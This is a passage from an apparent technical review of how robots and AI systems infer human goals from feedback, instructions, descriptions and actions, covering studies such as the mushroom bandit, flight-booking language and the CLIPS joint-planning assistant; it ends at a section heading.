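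The calculation is computationally demanding, because normalising the likelihood means solving a planning problem for every reward function Alice might have written. To approximate it with less computation, the robot works out how it would behave in M under the written function, pretends it has watched an expert behave that way β times, and runs ordinary IRL on these imaginary demonstrations. The more it trusts Alice as a designer, the more demonstrations it imagines. The approximation is reasonable because the written function mainly carries information about which behaviour is good in M.

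An instruction can be interpreted in the same way as a written reward function. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) show that a pragmatic listener who reasons about a reward-maximising speaker is solving the inverse reward design problem, provided the listener knows how many future decisions the speaker had in mind. Alice's robot should therefore interpret "keep off the grass" as cautiously as it would a reward function she wrote. If she was thinking of a garden, the robot should not conclude that it may cross lava because she didn't mention it.

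### Combining kinds of feedback

People rarely stick to one way of making themselves understood. If each piece of feedback depends only on the reward function, and not on the other pieces, the robot can multiply the likelihoods:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) · … · P(cₙ | r)

Each factor has its own choice set, grounding and β. Suppose the robot has heard "no water" and starts to walk round the lake, while the speaker holds an off switch and doesn't press it. Pressing it would leave the robot on the near bank, which under objective 1 is worth 1 to her, while the walk is worth 0. With β = 2, she would let the robot carry on 12 per cent of the time under objective 1 and 88 per cent of the time under objective 2. Her inaction therefore multiplies the odds on objective 2 by about 7.4 and raises its probability from 0.70 to 0.95.

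Speakers can easily violate this assumption of *conditional independence*. A speaker who says "no water" twice probably thinks the robot didn't hear her the first time. The formula still counts the repetition as new evidence and raises the probability of objective 2 from 0.70 to 0.85.

Jeon and colleagues combined different kinds of feedback to teach a simulated robot arm to balance efficiency against its distance from a table and from a person. A hand-written reward function worked in two training scenes, but many other reward functions fitted the same behaviour and led to quite different movements in two new scenes. Adding one improved trajectory and one comparison ruled out enough of them that every remaining function gave the right movement in all four scenes. In a separate grid-world experiment, the robot chose which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations were more useful at first,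 when the robot knew little, and comparisons were more useful later for settling details.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested combinations on a larger scale, simulating six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. They trained a separate reward model on each kind. Several did as well as or better than pairwise comparisons, the usual choice. Averaging the six models matched the best single kind for one simulated runner, but for a two-legged walker it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse.

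Averaging separately trained reward models may cause trouble because the models may put their rewards on different scales, whereas the Bayesian formula multiplies likelihoods for one shared reward function. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) follows the formula. It trains a neural network to give a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each state, and fits the network to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops at once, with a likelihood for each. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is about the best achievable with the true reward function, the joint method scored 100, 100 and 95 in three grid worlds, while averaging separately trained models scored 94, 55 and 47.

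Some of that success comes from having more data. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount of feedback fixed, a single informative kind often beat a mixture in the grid worlds, though mixtures still did well in the control tasks. Even when the total wasn't fixed, demonstrations alone beat all four kinds together in a spacecraft-landing task.

The joint method also coped with some wrong assumptions about the person. In two of the grid worlds, the researchers corrupted one kind of simulated feedback at a time, making the comparisons, ratings or stops noisier or less well calibrated than the method assumed. The joint method kept at least 90 per cent of its performance, while methods that relied on the corrupted kind alone sometimes kept only 10 per cent. Corrupted demonstrations did much more damage, cutting the joint method to between 38 and 50 per cent of its performance.

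Another approach converts all feedback into one format. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes a method that treats many kinds of feedback as orderings of better and worse behaviour and learns a reward model from them. Baur and colleagues object that a common format can hide information specific to one kind of feedback, and that not every kind fits it.

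Which kind of feedback narrows down the reward most depends on how much feedback the person gives. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the constraint form of the model, in which the person never makes a mistake. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, because each one shows that a single trajectory beats many others. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can also rank two bad trajectories, while a demonstration only identifies the best trajectory from some starting point.

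Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous. This is another way to understand Alice's difficulty, since no amount of feedback of any kind can reveal the weight of lava in a world without lava. Their teaching algorithm therefore first selects a varied set of environments and then chooses the feedback to give in each. The resulting reward functions led to perfect behaviour in environments the algorithm had not used in a simple grid world, and to nearly perfect behaviour in a grid world with lava. Feedback spread at random over the environments did worse with the same budget.

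These experiments all used simulated people, and none used sentences. The "descriptive" feedback of Metz and colleagues, which gave some of their best results, consists of numerical scores for clusters of similar states and actions, computed from the true reward function. The results show how useful a good description could be, but a person would have to put it into words, and the robot would have to work out what those words refer to.

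### The choice of feedback type

When a person has several ways to communicate, her choice among them is itself informative. Jeon and colleagues call it a *meta-choice*. Conditional independence fails because what she says depends on what else she could have done. They model her as making a Boltzmann choice among the types of feedback, then another within the chosen type. The reward of a type is the average reward of the behaviour she can expect it to produce, and a separate parameter, β₀, sets how reliably she picks the better type.

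Suppose the speaker by the lake also has a button that makes the robot stand still. Under objective 1, the button is worth 1 to her, but speaking is worth only 0.79 because she may choose her words badly or the robot may misinterpret them. Under objective 2, the button is worth 0 and speaking is worth 0.29. With β₀ = 2, she speaks 40 per cent of the time under objective 1 and 64 per cent under objective 2. Her choice to speak is therefore evidence for objective 2, and together with the words "no water" it raises the probability of objective 2 from 0.70 to 0.79.

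Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world with lava, where a simulated person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout every available correction led through lava, so it made sense for the person to switch the robot off. A robot that took the meta-choice into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the switch-off itself. In another layout the person corrected the robot when she could have switched it off, and the robot learned from this how much she cared about reaching the goal. The advantage of modeling the meta-choice grew with β₀.

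The inference can also mislead. If the speaker by the lake has forgotten about the button, the rise from 0.70 to 0.79 has no basis. When the simulated person in the grid world picked her type of feedback at random, a robot that assumed she had picked it carefully formed badly distorted beliefs and chose worse behaviour. When she picked with even moderate care, a wrong value of β₀ distorted the robot's beliefs very little. Jeon and colleagues conclude that a robot should ignore the meta-choice if the person seems poor at choosing between types. The larger experiments by Metz and colleagues and by Baur and colleagues leave the question open, because the researchers decided how much feedback of each type the robot would get.

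## Instructions compared with descriptions

In the lake example, every utterance told the robot where it could go. These were *instructions*, which fix an action or part of a policy. The speaker could instead have given a *description*, which says what is valuable or harmful without saying what to do. For example, she could have said that water would ruin the robot's motors and left the route to the robot. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) ask when a helpful speaker should prefer one to the other. They find that the answer depends on how many decisions the listener will make without further help. A listener can therefore treat the speaker's choice between the two as evidence of how widely she meant her words to apply.

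### The mushroom bandit

The setting is a foraging trip on which a guide knows what every mushroom is worth and a tourist doesn't. Mushrooms come in three colours and three textures, and the reward for picking one is the value of its colour plus the value of its texture:

| | Green (+2) | Red (0) | Blue (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted (+1) | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Solid (0) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Striped (−1) | 1 | −1 | −3 |

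Each patch contains three of the nine kinds of mushroom, so there are 84 possible patches. The tourist picks one mushroom from each patch he visits. This is a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options described by their features, and no choice affects what comes next. The repeated game that Milli and colleagues analysed has the same structure.

The guide sees the first patch but not the later ones, and she may say only one thing. An instruction names one of the nine kinds, such as "take the spotted red one". A literal listener takes that kind whenever he finds it and otherwise picks at random. The instruction is therefore a *partial policy*, which specifies what to do in some patches but not others.

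A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2". With six features and five possible values from −2 to 2, there are 30 descriptions, many of them false. The literal listener believes the value he is told. He starts with no opinion about the other features, so his expected value for each of them stays at zero. He then picks a mushroom by the Boltzmann rule, with an inverse temperature of 3, so he usually takes the one with the highest expected reward.

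### The first patch and the later ones

The *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions the listener will make after the utterance. At H = 1 the guide is standing next to the tourist and he makes one choice. At a long horizon he is mostly on his own, so H measures his autonomy. The guide chooses her words by the Boltzmann rule, and the reward she attaches to an utterance is the average the tourist can expect per patch:

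U(u) = (1/H) · U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_future(u)

Here U_present is the expected reward in the patch she can see, and U_future is the expected reward in a patch drawn at random from all 84.

In the visible patch an instruction is hard to beat, because the guide can simply name the best mushroom. In a later patch the same kind of mushroom is present only a third of the time. When it is missing, the tourist picks at random from the other eight kinds. All nine values sum to zero, so if the named kind is worth v, the others average −v/8. The expected reward of an instruction in a later patch is therefore:

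U_future = (1/3) · v + (2/3) · (−v/8) = v/4

The best instruction for later patches, "take the spotted green one", yields a reward of only 0.75 there. The description "green is +2" yields 1.28, because it applies to three kinds of mushroom instead of one, and 64 of the 84 patches contain at least one of the three.

Suppose the first patch contains a spotted red, a solid red and a solid blue mushroom. The table gives the expected reward of four things the guide could truthfully say or sensibly ask, first in each type of patch and then averaged over three horizons:

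| Utterance | First patch | Later patch | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.33 | 1.28 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

At H = 1 the instruction is best. At H = 2 the guide should instead warn the tourist about blue, which helps him both here and elsewhere. At H = 4 she should tell him about green, even though no green mushroom is in sight. Sumers and colleagues found the same progression when they simulated a nearly optimal guide. As the horizon grew, she went from directing the tourist to a spotted red mushroom to describing blue, and then to describing green.

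Across all 84 first patches, a guide who could only instruct earned the tourist an average of 1.75 at H = 1, the highest possible. A guide who could only describe did nearly as well, because with only three mushrooms in a patch, a description can often single out the best one. At longer horizons, the describing guide did better than the instructing guide. The instructing guide still favoured the visible patch at H = 10, because no instruction was much use in other patches.

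Instructions do better relative to descriptions when each patch contains more mushrooms. If all nine kinds are present, the guide can still name the best one, but no description identifies it. "Green is +2" leaves the tourist choosing among three green mushrooms worth 2 on average, when the best mushroom is worth 3. A bigger patch is also more likely to contain the kind the guide named earlier. With n of the nine kinds in every patch, an instruction's expected reward in later patches is v(n − 1)/8, so it doubles between n = 3 and n = 5. This second advantage depends on the world having only nine kinds of mushroom. An agent that rarely meets the same option twice would get little lasting use from an instruction, however many options it had each time.

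### Inferring the horizon

A literal listener who hears "take the spotted red one" learns only what to do about spotted red mushrooms. A pragmatic listener can also infer the values of features, but the correct inference depends on the guide's horizon.

In practice the listener rarely knows how far ahead the speaker was thinking. If he assumes a horizon of H = 1, he will take every remark to be about the mushrooms in front of him and generalise too little. If he assumes a long horizon, he may conclude from "take the spotted red one" that spotted red mushrooms are among the best anywhere, when the guide only meant that the other two in this patch were worse.

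Sumers and colleagues therefore let the listener treat the horizon as a second unknown. He considers every combination of horizon and feature values, and then sums over the horizons:

P(w | u, s) ∝ Σ P(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w)

Here w stands for the values of the six features and s for the first patch.

The type of utterance helps the listener infer the guide's horizon, because guides with short horizons prefer instructions and guides with long horizons prefer descriptions. Suppose the guide in the example can choose only from the four utterances in the table, with β = 3, and the listener thinks horizons of 1 and 4 are equally likely. She would give the instruction 55 per cent of the time at H = 1 but only 10 per cent of the time at H = 4. Hearing the instruction therefore raises his probability for H = 1 from 0.5 to 0.84, while hearing "green is +2" raises his probability for H = 4 to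 0.97. These figures assume that he already knows what the features are worth. Since he doesn't, he has to make the same comparison for every possible set of values.

In the simulations, the listener chose the same mushroom in the first patch whether he was instructed to take the spotted red one or told that spots were valuable. He inferred a short horizon from the instruction, so he drew only weak conclusions about other patches. The description led him to infer a longer horizon and to learn that spots in particular were valuable, knowledge he could use in any patch.

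### The experiment

To test whether people choose their words this way, the researchers recruited 119 participants online to play the guide. Each participant advised 28 tourists. A tourist's itinerary showed one visible patch followed by zero, one or three unknown ones, for a horizon of 1, 2 or 4. Participants chose each utterance from drop-down menus containing nine instructions and 16 descriptions. The researchers had removed the neutral features (red and solid) and the value zero from the menus. Participants never saw how the tourists fared, so they had to judge for themselves what would help. After the researchers excluded people who failed the comprehension or attention checks, 99 participants and 2,772 utterances remained.

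Participants favoured instructions at horizon H = 1 and descriptions at H = 2 and H = 4. The shift between H = 1 and H = 2 was very clear, and the further shift between H = 2 and H = 4 was only just statistically significant. Three participants gave only instructions, and three gave only descriptions.

The researchers then gave each utterance to several artificial listeners and calculated the average reward each listener would earn over all 84 patches. Picking at random earns an average of 0, and picking with perfect knowledge earns 1.75. The researchers also let the listeners keep learning from experience, starting with what they knew from the utterance, and measured *regret*, the total reward a listener misses by not always taking the best mushroom.

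| Listener | Average future reward | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Learns alone, hears nothing | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

All the pragmatic listeners beat the literal one, and those that assumed a fixed horizon did worse than those that knew or inferred it. The listener that had to infer the horizon even earned slightly more than the one that was told it. Sumers and colleagues suggest that participants didn't follow the theory exactly, so a listener that was more flexible about the horizon could fit them better. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. They had also set β to 3 because that value worked best on these same utterances, and at β = 2 both listeners score 0.93. On regret, the listener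 that knew the horizon did slightly better. It is safer to conclude that having to infer the horizon barely hurts a listener's performance.

On the 1,203 instructions, interpreting the speaker pragmatically instead of literally raised the average future reward by 0.42, because the listener could turn an order about one kind of mushroom into beliefs about its colour and texture. On the 1,569 descriptions, pragmatic interpretation lowered the reward slightly, by 0.07.

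The literal listener's obedience also became more of a problem as he gained experience. Of the instructions participants gave, 57 per cent named a mushroom that was not the best kind overall, usually because the best kind wasn't in the patch. A literal listener told to take solid green mushrooms keeps taking them after he has worked out that spotted green ones are probably worth more. This is the drawback of obedience that Milli and colleagues described, except that here the guide has made no mistake. Her instruction was right for the patch she could see, but the listener applies it too widely.

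### True and exaggerated descriptions

The loss on descriptions comes from the assumption that the guide cares only about reward. In the example patch, "spotted is +1" leads the literal listener to the spotted red mushroom 91 per cent of the time. "Spotted is +2" is false but leads him there more than 99 per cent of the time, which raises the expected reward from 0.82 to 0.99. The false description also leads to more reward in later patches, 0.64 against 0.56. A guide who follows the model will therefore exaggerate, like the reward-maximising speaker described earlier. A listener who hears "spotted is +1" still gives a substantial probability to +2.

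Participants almost always chose the true value, so the pragmatic listener was discounting statements it could have taken as true. Based on the averages above, a listener that interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have earned about 0.98, more than any listener the researchers tested.

The attention checks may have encouraged some of this honesty. In eight extra trials, participants had to state the value of a feature chosen for them, and the researchers dropped anyone who gave the true value fewer than seven times. The only values available in these trials were −1 and +1, so the checks could detect wrong signs but not exaggeration.

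A speaker with a longer horizon also has less reason to exaggerate. In a further simulation from their 2021 paper, Sumers and colleagues found that a reward-maximising speaker became more truthful when she considered more of the choices the listener might face. In the mushroom world, this is partly an artefact of the scale, because the most useful description for later patches, "green is +2", is true and +2 is the scale's maximum.

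Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, modelled a speaker who cares about both the accuracy of the listener's beliefs and the quality of the listener's decisions. They tested the model in a signalling game where a true statement can be useless and a false one useful. People pursued both aims, and when the aims conflicted, they made a graded tradeoff between truth and usefulness rather than giving either absolute priority. An agent should therefore treat a description as good evidence that it is true, but allow for some distortion when the listener's next choice matters a lot.

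### Feedback in free language

The mushroom model leaves out much of ordinary conversation. The guide speaks once, and the tourist can't reply. Every utterance has a fixed meaning that both already know. The tourist also never has to plan, because each pick is independent of the others. Several studies have relaxed the first two restrictions by letting people write what they liked over multiple rounds.

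For *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired up 208 people to play a game of ten rounds. In each round the learner steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes, some worth points and some costing them. The teacher could see what the shapes were worth and, after each round, could send any messages she wanted. The researchers sorted the messages into three forms:

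- *Evaluative* feedback praises or criticises what the learner just did ("good job"). It appeared in 63 per cent of rounds.
- *Descriptive* feedback says which features are good or bad ("I think Yellow is bad"). It appeared in 34 per cent.
- *Imperative* feedback says what the learner should have done ("Top left would have been better"). It appeared in 6 per cent.

Their method reduces each message to two things: a sentiment score ζ, which is positive for praise and negative for criticism, and a vector f of the features that the message is about. For "good job", f counts the features of the objects the learner has just collected. For "top left would have been better", it counts the features of the objects in that corner. For "yellow is bad", it contains only the colour yellow. The model then assumes that the sentiment reflects the teacher's reward weights w, with some random noise:

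ζ = f · w + noise

The weights w can be found by linear regression. A Bayesian version gives a full distribution over the weights, which the learner updates after every message. All three forms of feedback can contribute to the same estimate.

Teachers in the chat game rarely gave imperative feedback, even though each round offered 124 combinations of objects and the mushroom simulations favoured instructions when there were many options. One possible reason is effort, which is not part of the horizon model. An instruction took a couple of clicks in the mushroom experiment, but a teacher in the chat game would have had to spell out which objects to collect. Another possible reason is that the feedback came after the round was over, when it could only help with later rounds, and the horizon model predicts that speakers will then prefer descriptions. The study can't separate these two explanations.

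The researchers then paired 148 new participants with artificial learners. One learner took messages literally and scored an average of 34.7 per cent of the available points. A neural network that learned to predict rewards directly from messages and behaviour scored 35.0. A third learner combined the literal approach with two simple pragmatic rules. It treated messages without any sentiment, such as "pink circles", as positive, and it lowered its estimate of every feature the teacher left out. This learner scored 42.8, close to the 44.3 of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores.

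In the chat game, the pragmatic rules helped most with descriptions, whereas in the mushroom experiment pragmatic inference helped only with instructions. The two results are compatible because the chat game's listener used the rules to fill in what the teacher had left unsaid, while the mushroom listener doubted what the guide had said.

### One request that does both

Many requests both instruct and describe. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) give the example of a customer who tells a booking system, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." She has selected a flight and hinted that she likes JetBlue. If that flight is the most expensive option, a system that learned only from her selection might conclude that she likes expensive flights. Her words suggest that the airline mattered more than the price, and she may well prefer cheap flights when the airline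 is the same.

Their model represents the customer's choice of words as a mixture:

P(u | θ) = α · P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ)

Here θ represents the customer's preferences. P_action is the probability that she would say u to get the best flight on the current list, and P_reward is the probability that she would say it to describe her preferences in general. The parameter α, which the researchers call *nearsightedness*, has much the same role as a short horizon. At α = 1, the customer cares only about the current booking. The mushroom guide weighs present and future reward in every utterance, while the customer speaks to get the best listed flight with probability α and to describe her general preferences otherwise.

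To get realistic language, the researchers had pairs of online workers play 813 flight-booking games. One player received a set of preferences over eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops, and told the other player, the assistant, which of three flights to book. In later rounds the assistant could either book a flight right away or ask for another message, and earned more points for booking without one. The games produced 2,568 utterances, ranging from narrow ones like "i like the flight that is $64" to nearly full lists of likes and dislikes.

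Each model had to pick the customer's favourite from three new flights, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. The full model, with α = 0.5, was right 59.1 per cent of the time. A version that learned only from the flights people selected was right 52.8 per cent of the time, and one that learned only from their descriptions was right 57.8 per cent of the time. For comparison, a model given three of the eight preferences exactly and no information about the rest would score 60.2 per cent. The test used the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, so accuracy with ordinary customers may be lower.

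The words were most useful in the first few rounds, because people tend to begin with what they care about most. After that they often repeated themselves, while each new selection still gave evidence about every feature, including those nobody had mentioned. Some utterances were useful mainly for the flight they picked out, others mainly for the preferences they described. Always using the right one of the two simpler versions of the model would have given an accuracy of 62.9 per cent. Lin and colleagues suggest that a future system might switch between them, depending on the utterance or on information about the user. The listener that infers a mushroom guide's horizon already does something similar, but only for utterances labelled as instructions or descriptions, and a phrase like "the cheap JetBlue flight" has no such label.

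### Telling compared with showing

A demonstration, like an instruction, shows one behaviour and leaves the learner to work out the reason for it. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared demonstrations with free language in a version of the shape-collecting game. The objects differed in colour, shape and fill, and a hidden rule made some of the eight combinations good and the rest bad. Teachers either sent messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, learners who received messages understood the rule better, and the gap widened as the rules became more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. For example, a learner who sees her teacher collect mostly triangles may decide that triangles are good and miss an exception that the teacher could have explained in one sentence.

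In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, the researchers let some teachers see which objects were good but hid the colours, shapes and fills that the learners saw. When these teachers wrote messages, they had to refer to positions on the screen, and their learners did much worse. The demonstrations hardly changed, because a teacher can show the best route without knowing how to describe it. Although teachers found demonstrating easy, learners found it hard to work out the rule from a demonstration.

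An earlier paper with a similar title, *Show or Tell?* (2020), found the same pattern and reported a drawback of precise language. Teachers who could see everything often named the most valuable objects immediately but mentioned the worthless ones late or never. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) ran simulations with neural networks instead of people and found that demonstrations worked better for easy tasks and language for harder ones. Teaching through language also suffered less when the teacher was less competent.

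The advantage of descriptions therefore depends on a shared vocabulary. The mushroom model assumes one, since the tourist sees the same colours and textures as the guide. A robot whose sensors don't register spots would learn nothing from "spotted is +1", though it could still pick a mushroom that somebody pointed to.

Planning would complicate the comparison further. In the mushroom, chat and flight models, the listener makes one choice at a time, so he can act easily once he knows what is valuable. A robot that has to find its own way through a forest could know exactly what each mushroom is worth and still get lost. Its guide might help it more by giving it a route, or by telling it how the world works (for example, that a bridge is down), than by telling it what is valuable. Sumers and colleagues leave both kinds of utterance to future work.

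## Combining what people say with what they do

In most shared work, the person giving instructions is also working on the task, so her actions are evidence of what she wants too. For example, a cook who asks for "the pan" probably wants the frying pan if she is walking to the stove and the roasting pan if she is walking to the oven. Cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), a method built by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, uses both kinds of evidence. *Inverse planning* means inferring a person's goal by working out which goal would make her behaviour a sensible plan. CLIPS treats an instruction as a part of that plan that the person says aloud.

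The main test is a puzzle called Doors, Keys and Gems. A human and a robot take turns moving around a grid of walls and locked doors, and the human wants one of four coloured gems. Each key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The robot can fetch keys, pass them to the human and unlock doors, but it can't pick up gems. It sees the whole grid but doesn't know which gem the human wants. Her objective is a goal, meaning a set of end states that she wants to reach with the least total effort.

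### A plan for two

The human's best move depends on what she expects the robot to do, which depends on what the robot thinks she wants, and so on. Game theory offers solutions to this regress, but they are generally intractable and may require more strategic skill than people have. CLIPS avoids the regress by assuming that the human plans for both players at once and expects the robot to do its part. Psychologists call the human capacity to think as a "we" with a common goal *joint intentionality*.

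For each gem g, a planning algorithm works out a joint policy π_g, which gives a probability to every pair of actions the two players could take. With h for the human's action, r for the robot's and s for the state, it follows the Boltzmann rule:

π_g(h, r | s) ∝ exp(−β · Q_g(s, h, r))

Q_g is the expected cost of reaching the gem after these actions, so the formula has a minus sign where the earlier ones had none. CLIPS starts with a prior over 33 values of β, from 1/8 to 32, and updates it as the human moves, so the designer doesn't have to choose β. In the grid it also includes four ways of counting costs, two of which double the cost of most of the human's actions. This lets it account for a person who asks the robot to fetch a key that she could have fetched more easily herself.

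The joint plan comes from an earlier model in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), in which an observer watches a human and a robot work together. The model assumes that the two already share a plan, which would leave the human no reason to say anything. The paper acknowledges this but defends the assumption as an approximation that spares the observer from tracking what each player believes about the other.

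### From the plan to the words

CLIPS models the human's speech in four steps:

1. At each moment she decides whether to speak, with a fixed probability.
2. If she speaks, she runs the joint plan forward in her head and picks out the salient actions. In the grid these are picking up keys, handing them over and unlocking doors, but not walking.
3. She chooses a random subset of up to three of these actions as a summary. The summary describes objects instead of naming them, so "the robot hands over key 2" becomes "the robot hands over a red key".
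4. She puts the summary into English.

A large language model handles the fourth step. Such a model gives a probability to any string of text, and CLIPS uses it to score how likely the human's actual words are, given a summary. The prompt contains 18 examples that pair a summary with a sentence, such as a planned handover of a blue key with "Hand me the blue key." The language model never guesses the goal or chooses an action. Because several summaries could lead to the same sentence, CLIPS adds up their contributions. With c for a summary:

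P(u | s, π_g) = Σ P(u | c) · P(c | s, π_g)

In Jeon and colleagues' model, the designer had to guess which other utterances the speaker had considered. Here the alternatives follow from the plan. They are the other summaries of it that the speaker could have given and the other ways she could have worded them.

The researchers used base models, which are trained only to predict text. Models fine-tuned on instructions or human preferences tend to be overconfident, and if a model puts nearly all its probability on a few phrasings, an unusual wording would count as strong evidence against the right goal. In January 2024, OpenAI withdrew the commercial model used in the grid, which made the exact results impossible to reproduce.

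The mushroom guide chose her words for their effect on the tourist, but this speaker picks the steps to mention at random, even if mentioning another step would give the robot much more information about her goal. Ying and colleagues suggest that a more thoughtful speaker would mention the steps that distinguish her plan from the plans a listener might expect. The advantage of the simpler speaker is that CLIPS doesn't have to model a listener inside its model of her.

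### Weighing words and movements together

The robot starts with equal probabilities for all the gems and applies Bayes' rule at every step, using the joint plan for each gem to predict what the human will do and say. With t for the time step, this gives:

P(g | words, actions) ∝ P(g) · Π P(uₜ | sₜ, π_g) · P(hₜ | sₜ, π_g)

The symbol Π means that the factors for all the steps are multiplied. At steps where the human says nothing, the first factor drops out, because she is equally likely to speak whatever her goal is. In the 2023 model, however, silence is informative, because a speaker whose plan gives the robot something important to do speaks 95 per cent of the time. If she says nothing, she probably needs no help.

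In one of the test problems, the human asks for the red key when there are three red keys on the grid. CLIPS infers from her movement that she is heading for the yellow gem, and it fetches the key she needs to get there. To see how this works, suppose that the yellow, red and blue gems each require a different red key and the green gem requires none. The human walks towards the part of the grid that contains the yellow and green gems. The first two columns of numbers in this table are invented, and the rest follow from them:

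| Gem | Probability of her words | Probability of her movement | After words only | After movement only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Red | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Blue | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Green | 0.002 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

Her words rule out only green, and her movement makes only red and blue unlikely, so the robot needs both to infer that she wants the yellow gem. It can then also infer which key she means, although nothing in the sentence distinguishes that key from the other two.

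In another problem, the human asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem. A robot that followed the request literally would bring one, but a robot using CLIPS brings both, because its model of the speaker includes the chance that she mentions only part of her plan. Her request therefore fits well with a plan in which the robot hands over two keys, and the robot helps with that whole plan. In the order model of Milli and colleagues, the robot could interpret a poor order only as a mistake, but with CLIPS it can also interpret the order as incomplete.

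The dinner table example from the introduction is similar. The household goals include only matching sets of plates and cutlery, so the number of plates determines how many forks and knives the request is for.

A speaker may also mention her own part of the plan. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) gives the example "Can you prepare the vegetables while I knead the dough?" CLIPS can infer from this request that the shared goal is pizza. In the grid, a human says she will pick up a red key and asks the robot to unlock a blue door. CLIPS infers which blue door would let her reach the red door she plans to open.

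### Why the robot's own actions are not evidence

The joint policy also predicts the robot's actions. An onlooker should include a factor for those actions when inferring the shared goal, since what either player does is a clue to it. The robot must leave that factor out of its own inference, because its actions come from its own decisions and not from the human's plan.

Suppose a human wants one of two equally likely gems. She needs the robot to open a door to get the first, but can reach the second alone. The robot would be idle on 20 per cent of its turns in the plan for the first gem and on 80 per cent in the plan for the second. It doesn't know which gem she wants, so it waits and watches for three turns. If it counts its own waiting as evidence, each idle turn multiplies the odds on the second gem by 4. After three turns the odds are 64 to 1, and the probability that she needs no help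 has risen from 0.5 to 0.98. The robot therefore keeps waiting and becomes more certain, although the human has given it no information.

To prevent this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat the robot's actions as *interventions*, a concept from the theory of causation developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If somebody sets a barometer's needle to "storm" by hand, the needle no longer says anything about the weather. In the same way, an action that the robot chose for itself says nothing about the human's goal. Pearl writes an intervention as do(r), so the robot computes:

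P(g | words, human's actions, do(robot's actions))

This gives the formula above, with no factor for the robot's actions. Those actions still matter indirectly because they change the state. If the robot opens a door and the human walks through it, her doing so counts as evidence. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, earlier work on cooperative inference included the extra factor even when the observer was one of the players. The 2023 paper had already noted that an assistant using its model would have to leave the factor out.

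### Helping before the goal is certain

After the human has spoken, the robot may still be unsure which gem she wants. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost, weighting each gem by its probability. The posterior-mean robot in the order model averaged over possible rewards in the same way.

In one problem, the human asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. One leads to the blue gem, which is her most likely goal, and the other leads to both the blue and the green gems. CLIPS opens the second door. The researchers compared CLIPS with a rule that picks a gem at random, weighted by how likely it is to be the goal, and then acts as if that gem were certainly the goal. The random rule opens the first door 66 per cent of the time, which could leave the green gem out of reach. Over all the grid problems, it also led to plans 9 per cent longer.

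### What onlookers infer

Before anyone built an assistant on the joint-plan model, Ying and colleagues tested how well it matches human judgement. They made 20 short animations of a human and a robot working in six mazes. Each animation started with an instruction, which they showed to only half of the 120 participants. At four or five points in each animation, they asked participants to tick every gem that might be the team's goal.

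In one animation, the human can walk straight to the green gem, while a red door and a blue door separate her from the other three. She asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Before anyone moved, both the participants and the model favoured the yellow and blue gems as her likely goal. She wouldn't need help to reach the green gem, and if she wanted the red gem, she would have asked for the red door, which is closer to it.

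The table shows the average probability of the true gem. The first judgement comes before any movement, and a blind guess among four gems would give 0.25:

| | First judgement | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People who did not | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model without it | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

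The instruction provided most of its information immediately, but it usually left more than one gem possible, and later actions helped show which one was the goal. By the end, people who had never seen the instruction could infer the goal almost as well as those who had. Early information is valuable to an assistant because much of the work is already done by the time the human's actions reveal her goal.

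The model's probabilities correlated at 0.965 with the average judgements of people who saw the instructions. When the model did not use the instructions, the correlation with those judgements fell to 0.87.

### Testing the assistant

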